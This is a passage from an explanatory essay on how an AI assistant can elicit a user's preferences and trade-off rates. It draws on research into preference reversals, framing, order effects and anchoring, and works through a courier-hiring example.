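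Someone with these preferences could lose points indefinitely. He would buy the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer one because he prefers it, and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time. Of the eleven students the researchers interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing how this cycle works, and two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023) found them again in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference*, but people who correctly remembered their earlier choices could be less prone to them. If Ana's assistant asks for a price right after a choice, the two answers may agree because she remembers the first one.

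Reversals occur with ordinary and public goods as well as gambles, so they could also affect questions about Ana's errands. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes experiments that compared better consumer goods, such as a camera or video recorder, with cleaner air. People tended to name higher prices for the consumer goods but choose the cleaner air. This evidence applies to values more directly than most findings in elicitation research because the questions were about what people want.

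### Saving lives at a matching cost

The best-known example about public policy comes from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988). Participants considered two road-safety programmes, one of which would save more lives but cost more. One group saw all the figures, and most chose the programme that saved more lives. A similar group saw the same figures except for that programme's cost, and filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Most named a figure below the cost shown to the first group, which means that few of them would have favoured the programme at that cost.

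Made-up figures show why these answers conflict. Suppose the cheaper programme saves 30 lives a year for $10 million, and the other saves 100 lives for $50 million. The second saves 70 more lives for an extra $40 million, or about $571,000 each. Someone who fills in $30 million as the second programme's matching cost values those 70 lives at $20 million, or about $286,000 each. At $50 million, the programme costs $20 million more than she thinks it is worth, so she should choose the cheaper one. Anyone who chooses the $50 million programme values the extra lives at about $571,000 each or more.

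The matching cost is the cost at which a programme would be as good as the alternative, so the programme is better if it costs less than that and worse if it costs more. Procedure invariance therefore requires that asking for a matching cost and asking for a choice produce the same order. Yet an AI advising a transport ministry would recommend one programme if it had asked for choices and the other if it had asked for matching costs.

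Tversky and colleagues concluded that the weight people give each attribute depends on the task, which they called contingent weighting. When people choose, they tend to favor the option that is better on the attribute that seems more important, here lives, a tendency known as the prominence effect. When people match, they have to express one quantity in terms of the other, which draws more of their attention to the cost.

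*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, a recent paper by Persson and colleagues, reports a very strong version of this effect. The researchers asked 1,348 people, drawn from the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priorities, to act as policy makers. Participants first gave matching answers that made pairs of treatments equally good to them, then chose between the treatments in each pair. Indifferent people would have had no reason to favour either treatment, but the public chose the one with the lower health risk 92% of the time, and the experts did so almost as often, at 84%.

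None of this shows which form is closer to what people value. Choosing may let someone avoid an uncomfortable trade-off and so ignore a cost she would care about on reflection. But matching has weaknesses too. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, suggests that when people compare two differences, they may start by treating them as equal and then adjust too little. If so, the costs people give when matching understate how much more the lives matter.

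### What "how important" leaves out

The question of how important time is to Ana, compared with money, has no clear meaning until she knows how much of each is at stake, so asking it is not a good way to avoid these difficulties. Baron points out that most people will confidently say that life is more important than money, yet feel tricked when they are then asked whether one more hour of life for an unknown patient is worth $100,000 of their own money, even if they had to take out a loan.

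Suppose the assistant is choosing couriers for Ana, with prices from $15 to $35 and delivery times from one hour to five. The parcels are not urgent, and Ana can do other things while she waits. Decision analysts would use swing weighting, in which the person compares specific improvements. The assistant asks Ana to imagine the worst case, a $35 courier that takes five hours, and to say whether she would rather improve the price or the time to its best level. She picks the price, so the swing from $35 to $15 gets 100 points. The assistant then asks how many points the swing from five hours to one is worth by comparison, and she says 50.

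Dividing by the total of 150 gives weights of about 0.67 for price and 0.33 for speed, so saving four hours is worth half as much to her as saving $20. If each dollar counts as much as any other dollar within these ranges, and each hour as much as any other hour, saving four hours is worth $10, or $2.50 an hour.

Now suppose the expensive couriers stop serving her area, so prices range only from $15 to $25. Her trade-off rate hasn't changed, but the price swing is now $10, which is what four hours is worth to her, so both weights should become 0.5. If she instead repeats that price is twice as important, the assistant will infer that four hours is worth only $5, or $1.25 an hour. Given a choice between a $17 courier that takes five hours and a $24 courier that takes one, it would choose the slower one to save $7, although the four extra hours are worth $10 to her.

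Baron quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who calls this error "the most common critical mistake" in assigning weights. Baron also describes an experiment by Gregory Fischer in which people weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days, which ranged from 10 to 20 for some people and from 5 to 25 for others. Doubling the vacation range should have roughly doubled the relative weight on vacation, but it had no effect when people simply assigned weights. They came closer to doubling the weight when they judged the size of one swing as a fraction of the other, or when they adjusted the salary range until the two swings mattered equally.

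Swing weighting takes more effort than a question about importance, because Ana has to picture two packages and judge a ratio. It also doesn't fix every problem with weights. Baron reports that when an analyst splits one attribute into two, such as dividing the risk of disease into the risk of AIDS and the risk of other infections, people give the parts more total weight than they gave the whole. If the assistant lists price once but divides speed into collection time, travel time and punctuality, it may conclude that Ana cares more about speed than she does.

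### Prices that barely change with the amount

People often give little weight to the amount of a good when they answer a price question, even though naming the amount makes the question seem safer. In a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips that Baron describes, people said they would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. If they would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger, the price for each injury prevented per 100,000 people falls from $25 to $10. Using these rates to estimate the value of some other amount of safety would give two very different answers.

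This would also distort Ana's trade-off rate. Suppose she says she would pay $10 to save 20 minutes and, on another occasion, $12 to save an hour. The first answer implies $30 an hour and the second $12. If the assistant has only one of these answers, it can't tell that the rate depends on the length of the errand it happened to mention.

Economists who use such surveys, a method called contingent valuation, replied to this criticism in the 1990s. Michael Hanemann argued that insensitivity doesn't necessarily mean the measurement is faulty. He and others suggested that people may see wilderness areas as substitutes for one another, so each additional one saved adds less. Howard Schuman argued that careful surveys could make answers more sensitive to quantity. A panel convened by the US government's oceans agency recommended asking people whether they would pay a stated sum, arguing that this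 is more like an ordinary purchase.

The substitution argument is reasonable in principle, and Ana might well value a second free hour less than the first. Baron's main objection is that it predicts the wrong result when the question is reversed. If the last remaining area is the most precious, people should demand more than twice as much to give up two areas as to give up one. But in experiments, the payments people demanded rose less than in proportion to the loss. His evidence on the panel's recommendation is also discouraging. When a large survey asked people to name a price, they would pay 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. With yes-or-no questions, the difference was only 34%, and the estimated value of one area was higher than that of three.

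Baron thinks most of these results fit a simpler explanation, that people respond to how important a type of good seems and ignore the amount. Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was, as a multiple of a standard loss to society. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. An alcohol-related death averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, and the results for the other causes were similar. The two groups therefore agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about 100.

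Ana's assistant cannot solve this just by asking for a price "per hour". Baron and a colleague found that the price people named for each death prevented did not depend on whether a device prevented one death or ten. People could be applying a consistent rate, but they would also answer this way if they attached roughly the same sum to "saving lives" whatever the unit. The assistant should ask Ana about several amounts of time side by side, such as 20 minutes, an hour and an afternoon, so that she can compare her prices. It can also ask how much time a courier would have to save her to be worth $25.

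Another check uses a third good. If Ana says that a convenience is worth $50 or two hours of her time, she should value an hour at about $25. If the figures are inconsistent, Baron recommends having the person make the judgements again.

The assistant should also not assume that people place no value on something because they refuse to name a price for it or say they would pay nothing. Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which 35% of people gave one of these two responses when asked about better air quality, yet reported on other scales that they valued it strongly.

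### Ratings of separate options

Ratings are easy to collect and let a person react to one option at a time, but it is hard to know what they have rated. Baron describes a New Zealand study in which people judged public services ranging from government retirement income, which cost NZ$4.3 billion, to the national symphony orchestra, which cost NZ$8 million. One group rated each service's total value and the other its value per dollar. These are very different questions, but both sets of ratings rose equally with the services' actual cost. People also rated the value of a small increase in spending, with one group judging a 5% increase and the other a single extra dollar. The two groups' average ratings across the services had a correlation of 0.99.

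People seem to have reported how much they valued each service in general, whatever the question asked. Those answers help an AI list the services people care about, but they don't show where the next dollar would do the most good. People also tend to spread their ratings across the scale they are given, so Ana's 5 out of 7 for a courier may partly reflect the other couriers on the list.

Chatbot developers ran into a similar problem when they asked people to judge a model's replies. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover compared ratings, where annotators scored each reply separately, with rankings, where they picked the better of two. The two forms often implied different preferences, for human annotators and for AI systems doing the same job. A model trained on rankings also did better than one trained on ratings when judges ranked the replies, but not when they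 rated them. A developer who uses the same form for training and testing could easily miss that the result depends on the form.

### Letting a language model ask

In both of those forms, people judge replies that already exist. Language models have since made it practical to ask open questions and use the answers without a human interviewer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several forms of question in a study of 388 people. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to ask the questions and interpret the answers.

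Each person took part in one of three tasks: which online articles they would like to read, when it is morally acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. They spent up to five minutes describing their views or answering questions, then gave yes-or-no judgements on 16 new articles, 28 new bread thefts or 54 new addresses. The model estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case, using only what that person had told it. Li and colleagues scored the model on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, with extra credit for improving early in the five minutes.

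In three conditions, the model wrote the questions as it went along. In one it made up specific cases for people to judge, in another it asked general yes-or-no questions, and in the third it asked open questions. For comparison, another group described their preferences in writing without being asked any questions. In the article task, two more groups judged existing articles, which a program picked at random for one group and to cover many topics for the other.

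Answers to open questions predicted people's judgements about articles better than all the comparison conditions did, and their judgements about email addresses better than written descriptions did. On the moral task, they did about as well as written descriptions. People generally found answering the model's questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, though open questions were harder to answer than judging cases or saying yes or no.

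These gains were mainly in speed. The model's questions led to good predictions sooner, but the differences in accuracy after the full five minutes were not always statistically significant. In the email task, the model predicted slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information about them, so doing better than the descriptions was a weak test. Only asking about made-up cases did significantly better than asking nothing.

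The study also shows why people benefit from being asked. Those who described their taste in articles initially rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". General statements leave out cases that people recognise on sight, so it makes sense for an AI to follow an open question with specific examples.

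But the test scored each way of asking by how well it predicted yes-or-no judgements of short descriptions, which is what an article recommender needs. For the bread thefts, it is less clear that a person's quick verdicts express her moral views better than an explanation she has thought about. If the two conflict, scoring against the verdicts will treat the explanation as wrong.

Other researchers have trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from written profiles of people's taste in films, which a language model produced from their past ratings. The researchers removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific, and had a model write the question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model to ask the right question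 for each incomplete profile. The trained model begins with broad topics such as genre, then moves on to directors, and later to special effects and humour.

In tests, the trained model could ask up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it assembled with the original. A measure of overlap in wording, on which 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. However, another language model answered the questions instead of people. It looked up each answer in the full profile and reported no preference if it found nothing there.

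Like the test with REVOIR's scripted users, this one shows that the questioner can retrieve a stored profile efficiently, but not whether the same questions would help someone who is working out what she wants. Li and colleagues also tried simulated users, whose results predicted which methods would work best with real people for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. The order of questions needs testing with people too, since Hoeffler and Ariely found that starting with easy choices made students more confident but no more consistent.

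### Matching the form to the decision

Since no form is neutral, the assistant should choose the form closest to the decision it has to make. If it wants to predict which of two couriers Ana will pick when she sees both, it should ask her to choose between two couriers, because whatever makes her favour the prominent attribute in the question will probably affect the real choice too. If it has to draw up a shortlist for her, ratings are enough. If it will make hundreds of small purchases on her behalf, it needs a trade-off rate, which it should get from matching questions that cover the amounts it expects to deal with, or from swing weights if the options differ in several ways. Asking how important an attribute is, without specifying amounts, doesn't serve any of these purposes.

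When the assistant doesn't yet know what matters to Ana, it should begin with an open question and ask about trade-offs afterwards. Gregory and colleagues recommend this order for environmental surveys, because a description of a project's features may leave out the very things people value about it. They also point out that a survey's purpose determines which influences belong in the answers. A survey meant to predict a public vote should capture everything that will sway voters, including anger at a company that spilled oil, but if blame is legally irrelevant to what a damaged habitat is worth, the question should keep that anger out.

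The form of the question should also depend on how used people are to pricing the thing being valued. Gregory and colleagues suggest that people can price groceries fairly easily because they buy them all the time, but that cars and houses are harder to price and an endangered species may be impossible. Ana has probably paid for deliveries before, so a price question about couriers is reasonable. To learn how much she values an evening with her daughter, the assistant would do better to ask which errands she would drop to protect it.

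For important decisions, the assistant should ask in two forms, because using only one can't reveal a reversal. Suppose Ana chooses to pay a courier $30 rather than spend an hour on an errand, but won't pay $40. A week later, a matching question asks her what price would make the two options equal, and she says $20. Her choices value the hour at between $30 and $40, but her matching answer values it at $20. If the assistant treated both as noisy measurements of a single value, it would settle on a figure between them and become more certain of it each time it repeated the questions, even though neither form supports that figure.

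A better response model would allow for a different bias in each form of question. Comparing the answers can show the size of the gap between them, but not how much each form contributes to it, because there is no true figure to check them against. The assistant should therefore keep both answers and see whether the difference affects what it does. If a courier charges $15, both answers favour hiring it, and if it charges $45, both are against, so it isn't worth asking Ana anything more in either case. At $25 the answers disagree, so the assistant should show her both and let her decide.

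How Ana's assistant points out the conflict between her two figures will affect what she says. Nine of the eleven students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed an answer, but the interviewer became increasingly directive with those who resisted. The assistant should show her both figures together without suggesting that either is the mistake.

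## Wording the question: framing, order and anchors

After Ana's assistant chooses a form of question, it has to word the question. People's answers shift with how the options are described, the order in which they think about the options, and numbers they have just seen.

### The disease problem

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. The best-known example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A separate group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die,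 and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

If the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have answered differently under the other wording. The true share could be higher, because switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

The result has held up well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 people. They found an effect that was clearly smaller than in 1981 but similar across samples. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists four attempts for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, all successful, one of them with more than 7,000 people. The psychologist David Mandel had suspected that people might read "200 people will be saved"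 as "at least 200", which would mean the two descriptions were not equivalent. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, used more precise wording and still found the effect.

An AI that is learning someone's values will ask about much more than epidemics. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. When different people saw each wording, the gap between the two groups' average answers was, on average, half the spread of answers within the groups (d = 0.50). In a choice between two options, that is roughly equivalent to 61% of one group and 39% of the other choosing the same option.

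This average was too high, because small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. After adding estimates for the missing studies, McDonald and colleagues put d at 0.22, or about 55% against 45%.

Even the lower figure is weak evidence about morality in general, because about 85% of the pooled results came from the disease problem or a variation on it. The researchers also left out decisions that affect only the person deciding, so their findings are more relevant to how an AI should ask about public policy than to how it should ask about Ana's errands. McDonald and colleagues point out that d describes a group and can't show whether everyone shifts a little or a few people shift a lot, so the assistant can't use it to estimate how much a particular wording has moved Ana.

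### When the wording carries information

Some researchers deny that responding to a frame is a mistake. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because a speaker usually has a reason for choosing one over the other. Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* gives the example of a glass. Someone told that it is half full may wonder where the contents came from, while someone told that it is half empty may wonder what happened to the rest. People also like ground beef better when it is labeled 90% lean than when it is labeled 10% fat, and a shopper who sees the second label could reasonably suspect that 10% is a lot.

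People can also take information from the answer options. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. The highest option on one scale was "more than two and a half hours", while the lowest on the other was "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours on the first scale. Respondents seem to have used the scale as a guide to what was normal and answered accordingly.

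McDonald and colleagues reply that this defence has to succeed case by case, and that people's judgement is still unreliable if their answers change between frames that really are equivalent. Some of their evidence is also hard to reconcile with the defence. In 19 of the articles they reviewed, the same people saw both wordings and still answered differently. Those people had been given all the information that either wording conveys, although they may have forgotten the first by the time they read the second.

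The information in a frame matters more when the questioner is an AI. In an experiment, a participant who takes the wording as a hint is wrong, because the experimenter assigned it at random. Ana might well be right to take it as one, because her assistant composes each question from what it knows about her and about couriers. "Would you go as high as $25?" may reflect a real view that $25 is expensive. People also care who is speaking, and Klein and colleagues found that they agreed more with a quotation attributed to George Washington than with the same quotation attributed to Osama bin Laden. If Ana trusts her assistant, she may read its wording as advice and follow it, and the assistant would then mistake its own opinion for evidence about her values.

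Suppose that "It's only $25" makes Ana say yes 30% of the time whatever her hour is worth, and that otherwise she answers according to the formula. A yes should then raise the probability of the $40 hypothesis from 50% to 67%, compared with 82% for a yes to a neutral question. A no should still lower it to 18%, because she says no only when the hint hasn't swayed her.

If the assistant knows something relevant, such as that the queue is unusually long today, it should tell Ana directly and let her decide how much it matters. It can save any recommendation until she has answered. The question should describe both sides of the trade: "You could pay $25 and keep the hour, or do the errand and keep the $25. Which would you prefer?"

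### The order in which reasons come to mind

Even that question mentions the courier first, and the order may affect which reasons Ana thinks of. According to Weber and Johnson's account, known as query theory, a person judging an option asks herself a series of smaller questions and answers them from memory, often without being aware of it. She recalls the points on one side before turning to the other, and the task suggests where to begin. For example, someone selling a house starts with its attractions, while a buyer starts with its drawbacks. Recalling the first set of points makes the second temporarily harder to recall, much as hearing an old phone number can block the memory of a new one, so the first side ends up with more points than it would otherwise have had.

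This might help explain why students who had just received a mug wanted more than twice as much for it as other students thought it was worth. The owners would have thought first about what was good about the mug.

Weber and Johnson support the theory with experiments by the consumer researcher Stephen Hoch. He asked people to list reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, and varied which list came first. People came up with more reasons for the first list, and those who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch left some time between the lists and the prediction, the second list had more influence.

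So no order is neutral. If the assistant asks Ana for reasons for and against hiring a courier, the order may favour the side it mentions first if she decides at once, and the other side if she decides later. The assistant could ask in one order this week and the other next week, and see whether her decision changes. Hoch's participants were predicting purchases, so his results carry over fairly well to Ana's errands. They are weaker evidence about convictions she has held for years, because the reasons on both sides may come to mind easily.

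Surveys about public goods have produced much larger order effects. In one that Baron describes, people asked only about rescue equipment and staff offered about as much as others offered for all disaster preparedness, including the equipment and staff. But people who had just priced disaster preparedness as a whole offered far less for the equipment and staff. In a later study by Simon Kemp and a colleague, the questions began with a broad range of public goods and narrowed in several steps. People who answered this series would pay about 1/300 as much for the final item as people who had considered it alone.

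Someone who has just thought about disaster preparedness as a whole has a better idea of what the equipment contributes and what else she could spend her money on. Her later, lower figure may be the better considered of the two, so suppressed reasons are not the obvious explanation for a difference of that size.

The order of questions can also remind people of a principle. In a 1950 experiment, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they were first asked about letting American reporters work in communist countries. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern with North Korea as the other country. Someone who changes her answer because she noticed that fairness is at stake hasn't obviously made a mistake. So the assistant should consider what the earlier question brought to Ana's attention before treating the difference as a distortion.

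Weber and Johnson suspect that trade-offs between money and time are especially hard to think about. In their pilot tests, people could name the price of a can of cola or an airline ticket within a few seconds, but had much more trouble naming something that costs $400. They suggest that memory is organised around things like mugs and houses, with no ready category for the uses of a sum of money or a few free hours. In their laboratory, people buying and selling mugs had plenty to say about the mug but almost never mentioned other uses for the money. This evidence is early, but asking Ana what she would otherwise do with the $25, and with the hour, takes little effort. The assistant should let her supply the answers, because the price she gives may depend on whether she compares the courier with a cinema ticket or a parking fine.

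### Anchoring on an arbitrary number

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has just seen pulls the number they then give toward it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested this on 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then gave the most they would pay. Either answer could commit them to a real purchase.

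The 20% of students with the lowest numbers would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the highest numbers would pay $56. For Belgian chocolates, the averages were about $10 and $21. Each group had only about 11 students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but students with higher numbers tended to offer more for all six products.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices in mind, like Ana's "somewhere between $20 and $40". They can easily accept or reject a price outside the range, but an irrelevant influence can sway their decision about a price inside it. That decision then becomes a precedent for later answers.

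The students' prices were consistent relative to each other, even though their overall level was arbitrary. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, and it weakens one of the assistant's main checks, which is whether a person's answers are consistent. Ana might give sensible, rising prices for saving 20 minutes, an hour and an afternoon, even if all of them depended on the first figure she heard.

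Lack of familiarity with the products doesn't seem to explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, a second group whether they would do so for 50 cents, and a third group was not asked. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The averages were about 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group that was not asked. These people had heard the sound before they priced it, and the effect did not fade as they heard it more.

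Surveys that open with a stated price face the same problem, which economists call starting-point bias. Ariely and colleagues cite research on public goods in which people first said yes or no to paying a given sum, then stated the most they would pay. Their stated maximums were higher when the first sum was higher. Ana's assistant would be using the same procedure if it asked whether she would pay $25 and then asked for her maximum.

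### What later tests found

Anchoring on facts is one of the most dependable effects in psychology. Klein and colleagues replicated it with questions such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and found a stronger effect than the original research had. The evidence on prices is weaker. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes results for preferences as inconsistent and results for facts as robust. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), which pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices, likewise contrasts strong early results with weaker and less consistent later ones. In one large experiment, people rolled a ten-sided die to generate a price for a bottle of wine, and that price had no detectable effect on how much they would accept for the bottle.

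The source of the number seems to explain part of the variation. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 on a scale similar to d, and still finds a large effect after allowing for missing studies. But random numbers had less influence or none, as did numbers that people saw without comparing them with anything. Weber and Johnson also report that an anchor only has an effect if people use it in an earlier judgement, such as deciding whether a price is too high.

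*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that deliberately varied the conditions, whereas a review can only compare studies that differ in many ways at once. Anchors had less effect when they seemed less informative about the right answer, and more effect when they were more extreme or when people had other things on their minds. People who felt they knew more about the subject were also less affected. Ana, who has hired couriers before, may therefore be less influenced by a price she happens to see than someone who never has.

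These findings are only partly reassuring, because the numbers Ana sees from her assistant won't usually look random. She will assume that they reflect local prices or her own past spending, and anchors like that influence answers most. It might be reasonable for her to follow such a number when estimating what she should expect to pay, but the going rate for couriers doesn't determine what an hour of her time is worth to her.

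### Which influences people disown

If a number changes Ana's price, the assistant also has to decide whether the change is a mistake. The assistant can't tell from her behaviour alone, because someone who pays more after seeing a high number could be reasoning badly or could have an odd but sincere wish to pay prices close to numbers she has just seen. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and her irrationality from her behaviour without further assumptions. His *Three anchorings* proposes taking those assumptions from people's own ideas about when they are being irrational.

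Armstrong compares three reasons why someone might pay more for one box of chocolates than another: she has just considered a higher number from her Social Security card, the seller is polite while the other box's seller is very rude, or the chocolates taste better. He argues that almost everyone agrees the first influence is a bias, and he expects almost everyone to agree that the third is a preference. He expects people to disagree about the second, because manners have nothing to do with the chocolate but may be fair to consider when dealing with people. One reader wondered whether rudeness might be a good sign, since a rude seller would need excellent chocolate to stay in business.

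This helps separate the clearest cases, and it gives the AI a reason, independent of any theory of rationality, to ignore a random number. But Armstrong's evidence is his own expectation of what people would say, and several findings limit how widely the idea applies.

People can fail to notice that something has influenced their answer, even when they think it shouldn't. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which students compared the price they would want for a gamble with a figure made from their Social Security number. The figure affected their prices, but they denied that it had. The assistant can therefore usefully ask Ana whether a random number should affect her answer, but it needs an experiment to find out whether one actually affected it.

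There is also less agreement than Armstrong's first case suggests. For example, two of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed kept their contradictory prices and choices. Many people would presumably not want the wording of the disease problem to affect their answers, but those who took the wording as a hint from the questioner might stand by what they said. Even someone who rejects an influence may not know what she would have answered without it.

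People most readily disown the influence of random numbers, which is among the weakest and has less pull than that of informative numbers. This is the most awkward point for an AI, since the figures Ana is likely to meet are closer to the rude seller example than to the Social Security card example. If the assistant mentions that her neighbours pay about $40, she might see this as useful information or as pressure to conform. The assistant can ask her which it is, and her answer would apply to later cases of the same kind. Other people's opinions of what counts as a bias are a reasonable starting point, but she may not share them.

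### Measuring and reducing the pull

An assistant can measure the effect of a starting price by choosing it at random. Before each of several similar errands, it randomly picks $10 or $60, asks Ana whether she would pay that much to save an hour, and then asks for the most she would pay. Suppose her answers average $22 after the low price and $37 after the high one. Because the starting price was random, any difference beyond the ordinary variation in her answers must come from that price.

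pull = (37 − 22) / (60 − 10) = 0.30

Each extra dollar in the starting price adds $0.30 to her answer. In the experiment with the unpleasant sound, the same calculation gives about $0.49 per extra dollar.

A measurement from one person is rough. If Ana's answers to the same starting price typically vary by about $10 either way (a standard deviation of $10), even eight answers at each price leave a plausible range for the pull of about 0.10 to 0.50. She may also treat her first answer as a precedent, as Ariely and colleagues suggest. Her later answers would then stay close to it whatever price comes next, and the assistant would underestimate how much the first price mattered.

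A developer with many users can avoid both problems by giving each person a single random starting price. With 200 people at each price and a standard deviation of $20 between people, the plausible range would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.38. That range describes the question's average effect across users, so it doesn't show how easily Ana is anchored. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues draw on more than 50,000 answers given after an anchor and conclude that tests of an individual's susceptibility are unreliable. The assistant shouldn't label Ana as suggestible based on a few answers.

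Random starting prices reveal the pull but don't remove it. The average of $22 and $37 is $29.50, but if the assistant had used $100 instead of $60, a pull of 0.30 would have raised the second figure to $49 and the average to $35.50. Random prices do make comparisons between options fair. If every errand has the same chance of a high starting price, the assistant won't conclude that Ana hates queues more than traffic just because it mentioned a larger sum when asking about queues. How much the assistant should discount an anchored answer depends on its response model.

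The assistant does better not to introduce a number when it can avoid it. It can leave the box for Ana's price empty and explain the question without an example figure. A yes-or-no question is easier but requires stating a price, so the assistant might ask one only when a real courier has quoted a price.

When a question has to include a number, asking people for reasons against it reduces its influence. Weber and Johnson cite two sets of experiments in which an anchor had less effect on people who first listed reasons it might be irrelevant. Their theory is that an anchor makes people remember facts that agree with it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* favours an older theory, that people start from the number and adjust too little, but it also found that efforts to counteract the anchor reduced its effect. After mentioning $60, the assistant could ask Ana why that price might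 be wrong for her.

A warning alone has little effect. Ana can't easily correct for an influence she doesn't notice, and even when she's told about it, she doesn't know how far to adjust. In the same experiment, paying people for good answers and putting a page break between the number and the question also had little or no effect.

Asking the same question in opposite terms does for framing what a random starting price does for anchoring. Klein and colleagues repeated a 1941 experiment about speeches against democracy. In the original, 62% of one group of Americans said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 46% of another group said it should forbid them, although the two answers mean the same thing. The replication found a larger gap.

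An AI could easily get contradictory answers when it asks for permission. Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether it should be allowed to spend up to $25 without checking, and she says no. A week later it asks whether she wants to forbid such spending, and she says no again. Her answers suggest that she has no firm view, and if the assistant had asked only the second question, it would have taken her answer as permission. It should keep checking with her until she decides. A single contradiction could also be a lapse, since people sometimes change their answers to identically worded questions. The assistant should therefore look for the same conflict across several decisions before blaming the wording.

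### Anchors in an AI interface

All of these remedies assume that the assistant knows when it is showing Ana a number that might influence her. In an ordinary app or conversation, such numbers come from many places that nobody thinks of as part of the question:

- Suggested replies such as "$20", "$30" and "$40" imply that a normal answer lies between $20 and $40, much like the answers on the television scale.
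- A slider has a starting position and two ends. If it starts at $50, Ana has to judge whether she wants to go higher or lower, which is the kind of comparison that produces anchoring.
- A default spending limit invites her to accept or change a figure that somebody else picked, and she may take it as a recommendation.
- Example answers, such as "I'd pay $15 to skip a queue", supply both a number and an idea of what people are expected to say.
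- The assistant's earlier questions stay in the conversation. After "Would you pay $60?", a request for her maximum no longer starts from nothing.
- Ana's own earlier figures can work the same way, including a best guess she gives just before the assistant asks for a range.

The experiments described here used questionnaires and laboratory screens and did not measure most of these influences, so a developer would have to test how large each effect is. The evidence suggests that a price Ana scrolls past should matter less than one she has to accept, reject or adjust, so default limits and sliders deserve attention before the adverts at the edge of the screen.

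An assistant that remembers its users can also make the effect of an accidental anchor last. Suppose a slider that starts at $50 leads Ana to value an hour of her time at $35 when she would otherwise have said $25. The assistant saves the $35 and offers it as a suggested reply next month. She accepts it because it is what she said before, and the assistant counts this as a second, independent sign that $35 is right. To prevent this, it should store each answer with the question's wording, the order of the options and any numbers on the screen, and it should not treat Ana's agreement with a figure it supplied as a figure she came up with herself.

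## Asking for uncertainty: fixed intervals, roulette and quantiles

Even a carefully worded question may not reveal how sure someone is of their answer. If Ana answers "$25", her assistant can't tell whether she would be surprised to settle on $35 after thinking about it longer. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), illustrates the problem with two experts who both estimate a proportion at 50%. One is confident that the truth is close to 50%, and the other thinks it could be almost anything. Someone who saw only the two estimates would have no reason to rely on one more than the other.

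A spread shows how probable each possible figure is. An AI that learns by Bayesian updating needs one before it can start. Earlier, the assistant assumed that $10 and $40 were equally likely. If Ana provides a spread, the assistant can start from that instead. The spread also helps the assistant judge whether another question is worth asking.

Ana has to know what her range is meant to describe, because it could be the conclusion she would reach on reflection, the variation in her value from day to day, or the lack of any precise value. The assistant could, for example, ask about the figure she would settle on if she thought about it for an evening.

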